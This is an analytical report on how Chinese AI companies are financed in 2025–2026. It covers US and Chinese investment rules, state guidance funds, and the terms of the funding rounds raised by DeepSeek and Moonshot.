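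The U.S. government's actions fit the timing just as well, since the worst falls came in 2023 and 2024, the years of the executive order, the split-ups and the House report. The planned rule was narrow. The Treasury Department estimated from 2021–2023 data that it would affect about 106 deals a year by 60 investors, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rule To Limit Certain Outbound Investments* (2024). Such a narrow rule can't explain a 90% fall in investment across all industries, but fear of a wider one might.

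Interest rates therefore probably explain most of the decline up to 2023. Politics and the difficulty of selling stakes better explain why dollars didn't come back to China when they returned to the US. The effects of those two can't be separated in the figures because both problems got worse at the same time.

### The American rules

In August 2023, President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The rule took effect on January 2, 2025, and covers Hong Kong and Macau as well as the mainland. It applies to purchases of shares, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures and some stakes in foreign funds. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, allowed if they report it within 30 days, or outside the rule, because the government doesn't review deals one by one. If they get it wrong, the Treasury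 can force a sale and impose a fine of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024).

For AI, the main test is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Treasury proposed a much broader ban in October 2026.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
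|---|---|---|
| Model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | Banned | Banned |
| AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned or reportable, depending on the case | Banned |
| Model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Reportable | Banned |
| AI for certain other uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots, whatever the computing power | Reportable | Banned |
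| Any other AI | Unrestricted | Banned |

The ban applies to a Chinese lab only once it trains a model using roughly half as many operations as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022, and training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2024. An American fund could have bought a stake in the maker of a model like V3 and reported it afterward. Labs rarely publish how many operations they use in training.

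The rules have exceptions that are important to dollar funds. Americans may buy publicly traded shares, including those of Z.ai and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong. An American limited partner may put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that backs Chinese AI, or more if the fund promises in writing not to use the partner's money for restricted deals. Binding commitments made before January 2, 2025, are also exempt, so a fund that raised American money in the 2022 boom can still invest it in a Chinese lab until the money runs out. American citizens who work at foreign funds may not direct a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.

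Investors sent the Treasury roughly 100 reports in about 21 months under the outbound investment rule, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That is about 57 a year, a little over half the number of deals the Treasury had expected the rule to cover. Some of the missing deals were banned, and others probably never happened or went unreported. The Treasury issued its first penalty in July 2026, fining an American company $200,000 over a subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

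Congress wrote the program into law on December 18, 2025, in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Until then, any president could have withdrawn it. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, runs for seven years. It extends the program to hypersonic weapons and supercomputing, and to countries such as Russia and Iran. It also allows sanctions on some Chinese companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The act leaves the technical details to the Treasury, whose final regulations are due by March 13, 2027. Until they take effect, the 2025 rule applies.

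The Treasury's draft, published in October 2026, would drop the thresholds. The department argues that no single measure can pick out advanced models any longer. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), the new ban would reach any Chinese company that develops AI, including one that builds a product on somebody else's model, and so would probably cover most Chinese companies with an AI product. It could also cover an AI company registered abroad but run mainly from China. The draft's new exemption for deals below $50,000 would not apply to AI deals, because it covers only reportable deals.

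Purchases of listed shares would stay legal, so the ban would affect venture deals and stakes bought before a listing. The act doesn't require such a sweeping ban, and National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts many objections. The public can comment until December 7, 2026. The Treasury expects the whole proposal, which also adds biotechnology, to cover about 200 deals a year, according to The Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms* (2026). That is nearly twice its 2024 estimate for the existing program.

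### The Chinese rules

Foreign investors usually put money into Chinese AI labs through an offshore structure, which Beijing has made very hard to use. Beijing has no general ban on foreign investment in the labs.

The securities regulator discourages VIE contracts through its filing system for offshore listings. It prefers a company registered on the mainland to list its own shares in Hong Kong, and a company that keeps the VIE structure must convince the regulator that it needs it. Of the 470 companies that had filed to list outside the mainland by April 17, 2026, only 28 used VIE contracts, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). Since early February, only one company with VIE contracts, the software maker Manycore Tech, had won approval, and no new ones had applied.

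StepFun was the first to restructure, converting its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on April 3. Its investors include state funds, which need official approval to hold assets abroad. Regulators had also asked why a lab with so much domestic money needed a Cayman parent.

Later that month, Beijing showed that moving a whole company abroad wouldn't work either. Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents, had closed its original Chinese company, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new holding company. Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. On April 27, China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal on security grounds, as Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) and Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) recount. The American proposal would also close this route, because it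 would count a similar company run from China as an AI developer even if, like Manus, it built its agent on other companies' models.

Moonshot had more to lose than StepFun. It had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore, while its founder, Yang Zhilin, personally held 79% of the Chinese company. Bringing the investors onshore meant renegotiating their rights to sell their shares or get their money back. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which wants to list in Hong Kong, told shareholders in May 2026 that it would dismantle its offshore structure. Beijing had made clear that an exemption was unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. By mid-November, Moonshot was shutting down its Cayman holding company and transferring the investors' stakes, according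 to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

Foreign investors can stay in Moonshot. The company planned a joint venture, a Chinese company that foreigners may partly own, so that its dollar funds could keep their stakes. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) lists 5Y, IDG, HongShan, Capital Today and ZhenFund among the company's backers. But the new stakes are less convenient than the old ones, because before a listing holders need to convert their unlisted mainland shares into shares that trade in Hong Kong, which takes another filing with the regulator. Caixin also describes the legal limits on foreign ownership of large-model companies as a gray area, because these companies are subject to rules on data, algorithms and AI registration. The Decoder reports that leaving the offshore structure takes six to twelve months and could make it harder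 to raise foreign money afterward.

Since December 1, 2026, Chinese investors have also had to report investments made through overseas companies they control at least ten working days in advance, whatever the amount. The old rules covered only investments of $300 million or more, as Singh explains in *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*. The change gives officials earlier notice when a founder starts building a business abroad.

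### How much foreign money is left?

PitchBook tracks the share of Chinese AI investment that comes from deals with at least one foreign investor. Tng and George put that share at 9–10% at its peak between 2018 and 2021, 3.7% in 2023 and 7.1% in 2025. The value of these deals fell from a little over $2 billion in 2021 to about $0.3 billion in 2023 and recovered to about $0.7 billion in 2025. These totals include whatever Chinese investors put in, so the foreign money itself was smaller.

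PitchBook's peak looks far too low for a market that dollar funds had built. *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, a 2023 CSET study by Weinstein and Luong, found that deals including American investors made up about 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2021. That is about four times PitchBook's share, which should be the larger of the two because it covers all foreign investors. The studies use different databases and different definitions of an AI company, but those differences are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

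PitchBook most likely counts a fund as domestic if its managers work in China, even when its money comes from American pension funds. Its note doesn't define "nondomestic", but the number of deals supports this reading. Foreign investors took part in about eight (2.9%) of the 286 Chinese AI deals recorded in 2026 up to April 12. Together, HongShan, IDG and ZhenFund back dozens of start-ups a year, so eight would be very few if PitchBook treated them as foreign.

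Counting dollar funds run in Beijing as domestic understates the exit. Suppose these funds once supplied 30% of investment in Chinese AI and funds based abroad supplied 10%, and that each later supplied 5%. The recorded foreign share would have halved, from 10% to 5%, while the true share would have fallen by three-quarters, from 40% to 10%. ION's fundraising figures, which show the 90% fall, avoid this problem because they sort funds by currency.

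PitchBook's figure for the foreign share rose to 21.6% in early 2026, the highest since its series began in 2016. That is about $2 billion across those eight or so deals, so two or three big rounds could account for nearly all of it. The increase came just as Hong Kong's market reopened to AI companies, which fits the view that investors had stayed away because they lacked ways to sell their stakes. The 2025 American rule was already in force, but the Treasury had not yet proposed its broader ban, and Moonshot had not yet begun to move its investors onshore.

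## Who funds Chinese AI companies now?

Most of the money in Chinese venture funds now comes from the state. According to Wang, state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money that limited partners committed in 2024. Dollar funds fell from nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. Rhodium Group's 2024 study *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government-led funds' share of fund capital had already risen from 30% in 2020 to 41% in 2023. Adding state-owned companies raises the 2023 share to 78%.

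A fund with private managers may be investing mostly public money. Tng and George counted more than 140 Chinese AI deals with a government-linked investor in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018. Their count probably leaves out deals by private managers who raised their money from the state. The frontier labs are an exception, because most of their money comes from private investors, big technology companies and share sales.

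### Central government funds

China's industry and finance ministries set up the 60 billion yuan ($9.0 billion) National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. A state-backed manager in Shanghai runs the fund, which invests in young companies across the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars. Part of its money came from the "Big Fund", the government's much larger fund for semiconductors. The Big Fund's three phases, launched in 2014, 2019 and 2024, total 687 billion yuan ($102 billion).

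A second central fund, the national venture capital guidance fund, opened on December 26, 2025. The central government put in 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) and hopes other investors will bring the total to 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion), according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). A national company invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Hong Kong–Shenzhen delta. Local governments, state companies, banks and private investors add money, and the regional funds then back smaller funds whose managers choose the companies. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reports that officials plan more than 600 of these smaller funds and want at least 70% of the money to go to seed and early-stage companies.

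The fund will run for 20 years, with ten years to invest and ten to sell its stakes. The state news site Huanqiu explained at the launch that ordinary Chinese venture funds last only seven to ten years, so most prefer companies that are close to selling a product. Early-stage projects received only about 9% of Chinese venture money in the first half of 2025.

The 1 trillion yuan is a target, and earlier funds fell well short of theirs. By early 2020, Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.6 trillion), but the funds had raised only 4.76 trillion yuan ($710 billion), or 43%, according to CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*. At that rate, the new fund would raise about 430 billion yuan ($64 billion). Even the full trillion, spread over ten years of investing, would be 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) a year, split among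 AI, chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, aerospace and other fields.

Reports also differ on how much the regional funds have. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each fund at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), while Wang puts their registered size at 30 to 47 billion yuan ($4.5 to $7.0 billion).

### Local governments

Provinces, cities and counties run most of China's guidance funds. Wang reports that the research firm Zero2IPO counted 2,178 funds at all levels of government by the end of 2024, with 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments, including money investors had not yet paid. Excluding infrastructure partnerships, the total was 6.44 trillion yuan ($961 billion).

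Local funds get their money from taxes, land sales, state companies and state banks. They usually want the companies they back to bring jobs and industry to their own area, so districts compete for start-ups. One district in Hangzhou gave Deep Principle, a start-up that uses AI for chemical research, a $2.5 million subsidy when it moved to the city, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. A local official also helped the company's founder find an office and housing for employees.

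Local funds also follow the central government's lead in choosing which industries to back. In November 2023, the industry ministry called humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology. Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker that had been little known for years, soon raised nearly 1 billion yuan ($149 million) from Shenzhen's state venture firm, a state-backed internet fund and private investors. State funds from Beijing and Shanghai later bought stakes.

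Since about 2021, local governments have had less to spend on direct subsidies, so officials rely more on guidance funds and directed lending, according to the American think tank RAND. Governments can recover money they invest in companies, unlike money they spend on subsidies.

### State banks

Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies stood at 3.63 trillion yuan ($542 billion) at the end of 2025, up 19.8% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). The central bank encourages this lending by lending to banks at low interest rates. In 2026, it expanded one such program, for innovation and equipment upgrades, to 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion) and cut the interest rate to 1.25%. These figures cover technology companies in every field, and AI's share is unknown.

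Independent AI labs can't easily get bank loans because banks want collateral. Rhodium Group found in its September report that Chinese banks readily accept data centers. Big technology companies can therefore borrow cheaply, and Tencent's long-term yuan loans carried a median rate of 2.8% in 2025. A lab that rents its chips has few assets to pledge. In Huxiu's reading of the report, a model company's value lies mostly in the knowledge of a few hundred researchers, which a bank can't take as collateral.

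Private companies of all kinds are also getting a smaller share of bank lending. State-owned companies are getting more, partly because they can press banks for lower interest rates, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026).

### Corporate investors

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have backed several of China's leading labs. A corporate investor can hold a stake longer than a venture fund can, and it may profit in other ways, such as by renting cloud servers to the lab. It can therefore accept a higher price or a longer wait than an investor interested only in selling the stake. Tng and George found that companies and their venture arms were most prominent in chips and hardware, especially in later rounds, where they often want to secure supplies or learn to build the technology.

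These investors have less cash to spare now that their combined free cash flow has turned negative, and their main businesses are under pressure. Rhodium Group traced 57% of the big cloud companies' 2025 revenue to consumer spending in China, through shopping, entertainment and advertising. Alibaba's adjusted profit from e-commerce fell 44% in its 2026 fiscal year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Alibaba now has to divide its money between stakes in other companies' labs and its own models and data centers.

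### Why the state prefers chips to models

The state's share of equity investment in Chinese AI since 2023 varies by type of business, according to Rhodium Group. In chips and servers, government guidance funds and investment platforms supplied 47% of the money, and banks, mostly state-owned, supplied another 14%. Direct government investment made up about 30% in AI cloud services, while companies that build models and applications relied mainly on private money.

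According to PitchBook, chips and computer hardware received $4.3 billion of the $10.5 billion invested in Chinese AI in 2025. If the state and the banks supplied 61% of that $4.3 billion, they accounted for about a quarter of all the money, before counting anything they put into software or cloud services. This is a rough estimate, and the true share could differ by a good deal, because PitchBook's hardware category is broader than servers.

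Rhodium Group expects the state to keep favoring chips over frontier labs, even if Beijing invests more aggressively, because chips are the higher priority in its industrial policy. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce. According to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), the investment bank CICC attributes the government's focus on underlying technology to that shortage. Chip factories and servers can also serve as collateral, and they show up in official investment statistics.

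In January 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), told government funds to concentrate on areas where the market doesn't provide enough money. Models have needed less of that help because private investors and technology companies already fund them. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* likewise found that semiconductors received the heaviest support, while model developers received less direct help.

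DeepSeek is an important exception. In June 2026, the National AI Industry Investment Fund was reportedly close to joining DeepSeek's first outside funding round, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the lab as partly state-owned and attributes its valuation in part to investors' belief that the state will support it. Other labs have less reason to expect state support. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's report, thinks the shortage of funding will make it much harder for Chinese labs to grow steadily, according to Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше за OpenAI*.

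### How did state-backed companies do?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which combines two databases of Chinese investment deals with registration records for 80 million businesses. Most government money passes through other funds before reaching companies, so the economists followed shareholdings through as many as four layers and traced more than 90% of the money to operating companies.

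The researchers found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion by mid-2023 and 45,419 companies that had received money from them. They use the $912 billion figure for both the funds' total capital and the amount invested, so companies may have received less. About $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies. Stanford HAI uses this estimate of state money, but its summary wrongly gives the number of recipients as 1.4 million, which is the number of AI companies on the business register. The researchers identified AI companies by keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation" in their registered descriptions, so the group is far broader than the developers of large models.

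Government funds put 23% of their investment into AI companies, only slightly more than the 21% from private funds. They differed more in where they invested and which companies they chose. Private funds invested mostly in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds also invested in poorer inland ones. At the time of investment, the average company backed by private funds had produced about three times as much software as the average one backed by government funds.

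Government-backed companies then increased their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023, a larger percentage increase than privately backed companies had. But the privately backed companies started with more output and stayed ahead in total. For example, a company that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many programs.

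Government and private funds had both invested in 4,115 of the AI companies, or 43% of those with government money. These companies made up 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio and 27% of the private funds'. The government invested first in about 71% of them. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, and the difference was larger for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think that private investors treat an official's choice of a company as useful information, perhaps about how well the company fits future policy.

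The study can't show that government money caused any of this. The researchers controlled for earlier software output, but fund managers also see things that aren't in a database, such as a founder's talent or connections, and may have picked companies that would have grown anyway. State funds often have instructions to invest early, so they would tend to invest before private investors even if those investors ignored them. A government shareholder may also help a company win public contracts, and the researchers accept that opportunities for corruption could attract private investors. The number of programs is a poor measure of their quality or sales, and the deal databases probably overrepresent large and successful deals.

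Beraja and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not judge whether what the funding achieved justified the money. Their data end in 2023, before most of the growth of today's frontier labs.

### The conditions attached to the money

Chinese investors often have a redemption right, which lets them sell their stake back to the company, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a listing date, valuation or revenue. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include this right and that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases.

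Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan ($15 million) on condition that the company goes public within five years or repays the money with 8% simple interest a year. If the company misses the deadline, it owes 140 million yuan ($21 million). By then, it may have spent the money on salaries and computing power. If the founder guaranteed the repayment, the fund can pursue the founder's savings and home. Founders who can't pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

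Redemption rights make a stake much like a loan. Funds have begun enforcing them aggressively as they struggle to repay their own limited partners. Guidance from China's highest court has added to the pressure. Investors now have to use a redemption right within six months of the missed target, so those who give a promising company another year risk losing the right. If several investors hold such rights, each also has a reason to claim before the cash runs out. Wang gives no count of lawsuits, so it's hard to tell how often these claims reach court.

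Founders with such a deadline have good reason to list early and to prefer products that sell soon over long research projects. The danger is greatest for a company whose costs rise every year, such as a frontier lab, because if the stock market closed to new listings, the company would have no new money just as its earlier investors asked for their money back.

Local funds often add a reinvestment quota, which requires the companies they back to bring some money or business to the area. A city might put 100 million yuan into a fund on condition that the fund's companies spend 150 million yuan there. A start-up that wants the investment may open an office or a factory it doesn't need. Wang notes that local officials usually change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that will show results before their next review.

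Fund managers who handle public money also fear being blamed for losing it. A manager who backs ten risky start-ups should expect most to fail, but officials have often judged each loss separately. Rhodium Group's 2024 study describes state funds, and especially banks, as notorious for strict scrutiny and caution.

### Attempts to relax the rules

The State Council responded to these problems in January 2025. It told officials to tolerate normal investment losses and stop judging funds by a single project or year, and it encouraged rules to protect managers who had done their work properly. It also banned local governments from setting up funds to lure companies from other areas, and encouraged them to reduce or drop reinvestment quotas. County governments now need approval from a higher level of government to start a fund.

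The national venture fund has no local reinvestment quota, and the finance ministry will judge it on policy results and compliance instead of short-term profits, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). Trial rules that Fujian province's commerce department posted in January 2026 require government funds to avoid copying each other's investments and crowding out private money.

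The changes may take years to reach the companies. The State Council only encouraged local governments to cut their quotas, and Wang, writing in 2026, found that officials still liked them. Wang also found that the 15- to 20-year horizon of national funds often shrinks to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company. The court's six-month rule also discourages patient investment.

### Is state money patient or wasteful?

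Supporters of state funding argue that private investors won't pay for enough AI research because it is expensive, takes years and benefits people who didn't pay for it. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* quotes a Chinese writer who makes this case and credits China's policy banks and guidance funds with supplying the "patient capital" needed. Some evidence suggests that the state has filled a gap. Rhodium Group's 2024 study found that public money had kept early-stage investment in China from collapsing along with later-stage investment after 2021. Deep Principle's founder told Tobin that help with even 10 or 15 percent of early research costs was a huge benefit.

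The evidence that state money attracts private money is weaker. Beraja and colleagues showed that private funds often invest after government ones, but the state supplies most of the funds' capital, so some of the "private" money that follows may also come from the state. Lee argues that the state can pay for data centers, power grids and chips but can't make customers pay for AI, and that private investors will stay cautious until customers do.

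Critics can point to many examples of waste. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush to build them a significant waste of computing power. Companies proposed more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. Many finished centers have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, and developers have abandoned more than 100 projects. More than 150 manufacturers entered the humanoid robot business within two years. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists the poor allocation of scarce AI chips among the wasteful parts of Chinese policy, but predicts that state support will speed up progress in an industry driven mainly by private companies.

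Wang thinks the waste is partly a side effect of a policy that works. About 500 electric-car ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors learned to build cars so cheaply that BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025. Competition among Chinese model developers has similarly cut the price of using their models by more than 90%.

The comparison with cars is less reassuring for frontier labs, because car makers could start with modest factories and expand as sales grew, whereas training a leading model takes a very large sum before the first customer pays. A system that spreads money across hundreds of local funds is poorly suited to providing such sums. The entire National AI Industry Investment Fund is smaller than DeepSeek's October round, and Anthropic raised about seven times as much in May 2026 alone. The state could help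 more by supplying computing power. Lee reports that officials were considering spending around 2 trillion yuan ($300 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, though they hadn't settled the details.

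## How much have the leading Chinese labs raised, and on what terms?

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports these totals from Rhodium Group. Huxiu notes that the 2026 total includes stock-market listings and later share sales, while the 2025 total covers only private investment. The totals are still comparable because none of the four labs had listed before January 2026.

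DeepSeek closed its second round in October, after Rhodium Group's cut-off. Adding that round brings the total to about 285 billion yuan ($42 billion), assuming Rhodium Group hadn't already counted any of it. OpenAI raised nearly three times that total in a single round in March 2026.

### Why DeepSeek took outside money

DeepSeek grew out of the AI research unit of High-Flyer, a computer-driven hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded with two university classmates, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. High-Flyer began trading on AI predictions in 2016. In January 2025, the Hong Kong news service etnet wrote that High-Flyer was the only Chinese fund of its kind ever to have managed more than 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), but that its results had worsened after September 2021 and its assets under management had shrunk.

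Even at its peak, High-Flyer could have paid for only a small part of what a frontier lab now spends. Hedge fund managers keep only a fee and part of the profit on their clients' money. If a fund of 100 billion yuan gained 10% in a year and its managers kept a fifth of the gain, their share would be 2 billion yuan ($300 million). That is about 6% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024.

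Liang paid for DeepSeek out of his own wealth for three years, with no plans to list the company and little effort to sell its models. Li's *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (2026) attributes his turn to outside investors to rising computing costs. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026) repeats a more specific account from The Information, in which Liang changed his mind after Anthropic's April preview of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026) quotes him from a November 2026 New York Times report: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

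DeepSeek also needed shares that would persuade its researchers to stay. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026) links DeepSeek's decision to raise outside money to aggressive recruiting by rival start-ups. Stock options do little to keep staff when nobody knows what the shares are worth or when employees can sell them. Z.ai and MiniMax had listed in January, so their staff could look up the price of their shares. An outside round gave DeepSeek's shares a price too. A venture investor told Caixin that the fundraising was meant to provide equity for staff and money for better models.

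### The first round

DeepSeek's valuation rose quickly during its negotiations with investors. In April, the talks were about raising at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By May, Caixin's sources put the valuation at about 300 billion yuan ($45 billion). The round closed in June, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). Many reports give $7.4 billion because they convert the rounder figure of "more than 50 billion yuan".

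The reports give the final valuation only as "more than $50 billion". If 300 billion yuan was the value before the investment, the post-money valuation was 351 billion yuan ($52 billion), and DeepSeek sold about 15% of itself. Liang's stake fits that estimate. He supplied 20 billion yuan of the money and held 81.65% afterward, so he would have owned about 89% before the round. UDN's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says he owned nearly 90%.

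Outside investors had to accept an unusual structure in which they put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership owns the DeepSeek shares. They share in any gain but have no votes, and they cannot sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. They also receive financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds. DeepSeek checked who was behind each fund to keep out unidentified investors. Several people involved told Caixin that the round was closed to foreign investors.

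The National AI Industry Investment Fund was the one exception. It invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and has no lock-up. But it put in only about $150 million for roughly 0.3% of the company, so it has little voting power compared with Liang.

These terms are nearly the reverse of the usual Chinese ones, and none of the accounts of DeepSeek's round mentions a redemption right. Liang had warned investors that he put basic research ahead of short-term profit and would keep releasing open models. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in May he repeatedly told them he was still committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

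### The second round

Within weeks, DeepSeek was looking for more money at a valuation of up to $71 billion. In July it told backers that it was pausing the round after a series of viral posts, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). In August it resumed the round, seeking 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) at a pre-money valuation (the value before the new money) of about 500 billion yuan ($75 billion), according to *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026).

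In early October, Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* put DeepSeek's funding round at 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) or more. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported on October 23 that the round had closed. It raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion). World Journal's *中國AI行業最大單輪融資 促DeepSeek梁文鋒身價飆550億美元* calls it the largest private fundraising ever in yuan.

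The table combines the investors' contributions in UDN's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, which relies on The Information, with the first-round figures above. "Others" is the remainder.

| Billions of yuan | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 ($3.0bn) | 0 |
| Tencent | 10 ($1.5bn) | 10 ($1.5bn) |
| CATL, the battery maker, and its chairman | 5 ($0.7bn) | 10 ($1.5bn) |
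| China Mobile | 0 | 8 ($1.2bn) |
| CITIC Securities | 0 | 8 ($1.2bn) |
| Monolith Management, a Beijing investment firm | 3 ($0.4bn) | 7.5 ($1.1bn) |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 ($0.15bn) | not reported |
| Others | 12 ($1.8bn) | 62 ($9.3bn) |
| Total | 51 ($7.6bn) | 105.5 ($15.7bn) |

Many of the new investors could become DeepSeek's suppliers or customers. They include the chipmaker SMIC, the memory-chip maker CXMT, China Telecom, the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely and the delivery company Meituan. According to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, most industrial investors hoped to work with DeepSeek in the future on applications of its technology, while financial investors cared more about the valuation and the likely return.

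DeepSeek again did not tie voting rights to investment. It gave investors limited information and almost no room to negotiate, and it screened who could buy in. Some companies could invest only through another investor's fund. At least one state investor stayed out because of the partnership structure.

State-linked investors supplied 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. That gives them about 5% of DeepSeek across both rounds, not counting any state money in the private funds.

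### Checking the price against the company register

DeepSeek hasn't confirmed its valuation, and published estimates differ. etnet's *DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion yuan ($91 billion), while IThome's *DeepSeek 新一輪千億級融資落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* gives 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's figure of $86 billion.

China's public company register offers a way to check. Every Chinese company records its registered capital, a nominal sum that its owners hold in proportion to their stakes. The sum has little to do with what the company is worth, but it grows when the company issues new shares. DeepSeek's rose from 16.4475 million to 19.9187 million yuan ($2.45 million to $2.97 million), so the new shares made up this much of the company:

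(19.9187 − 16.4475) ÷ 19.9187 = 17.4%

If Liang bought none of the new shares, his stake should have shrunk by the same proportion. It was 81.65% before, and 81.65% × (1 − 0.174) is 67.4%, exactly the stake that The Straits Times reports from the filings. Dividing the money raised by the share sold gives the post-money valuation:

105.5 billion ÷ 0.1743 = 605 billion yuan ($90 billion)

Tencent's investment implies the same valuation. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57% of the investors' partnership, which owns 17.27% of DeepSeek. Tencent therefore indirectly owns 1.65% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 605 billion yuan.

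Both yuan estimates in the press are therefore too high by less than 2%. Bloomberg's is lower because it divides a rounded 100 billion yuan raised by 17.43%, which gives $86 billion.

Subtracting the 105.5 billion yuan raised from the post-money valuation leaves a pre-money valuation of almost exactly 500 billion yuan ($75 billion), the same as reported in August. So when demand was twice what DeepSeek had planned for, the company sold more shares at the same price. It could perhaps have charged more, though nobody outside the negotiations knows how much.

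Liang gave up little control in either round. His management company runs the partnership and votes its shares, so he controls about 85% of the votes though he owns 67.4% of the company.

### Moonshot and StepFun

Moonshot raised smaller sums than DeepSeek but raised money more often, and its valuation rose faster. Press reports put its valuation at about $2.5 billion in February 2024, after a round led by Alibaba. It was still worth only about $4 billion in December 2025, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). Over the next ten months, its valuation rose to about $50 billion.

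| | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | not given | $4 billion |
| February 2026 | not given | $8 billion |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
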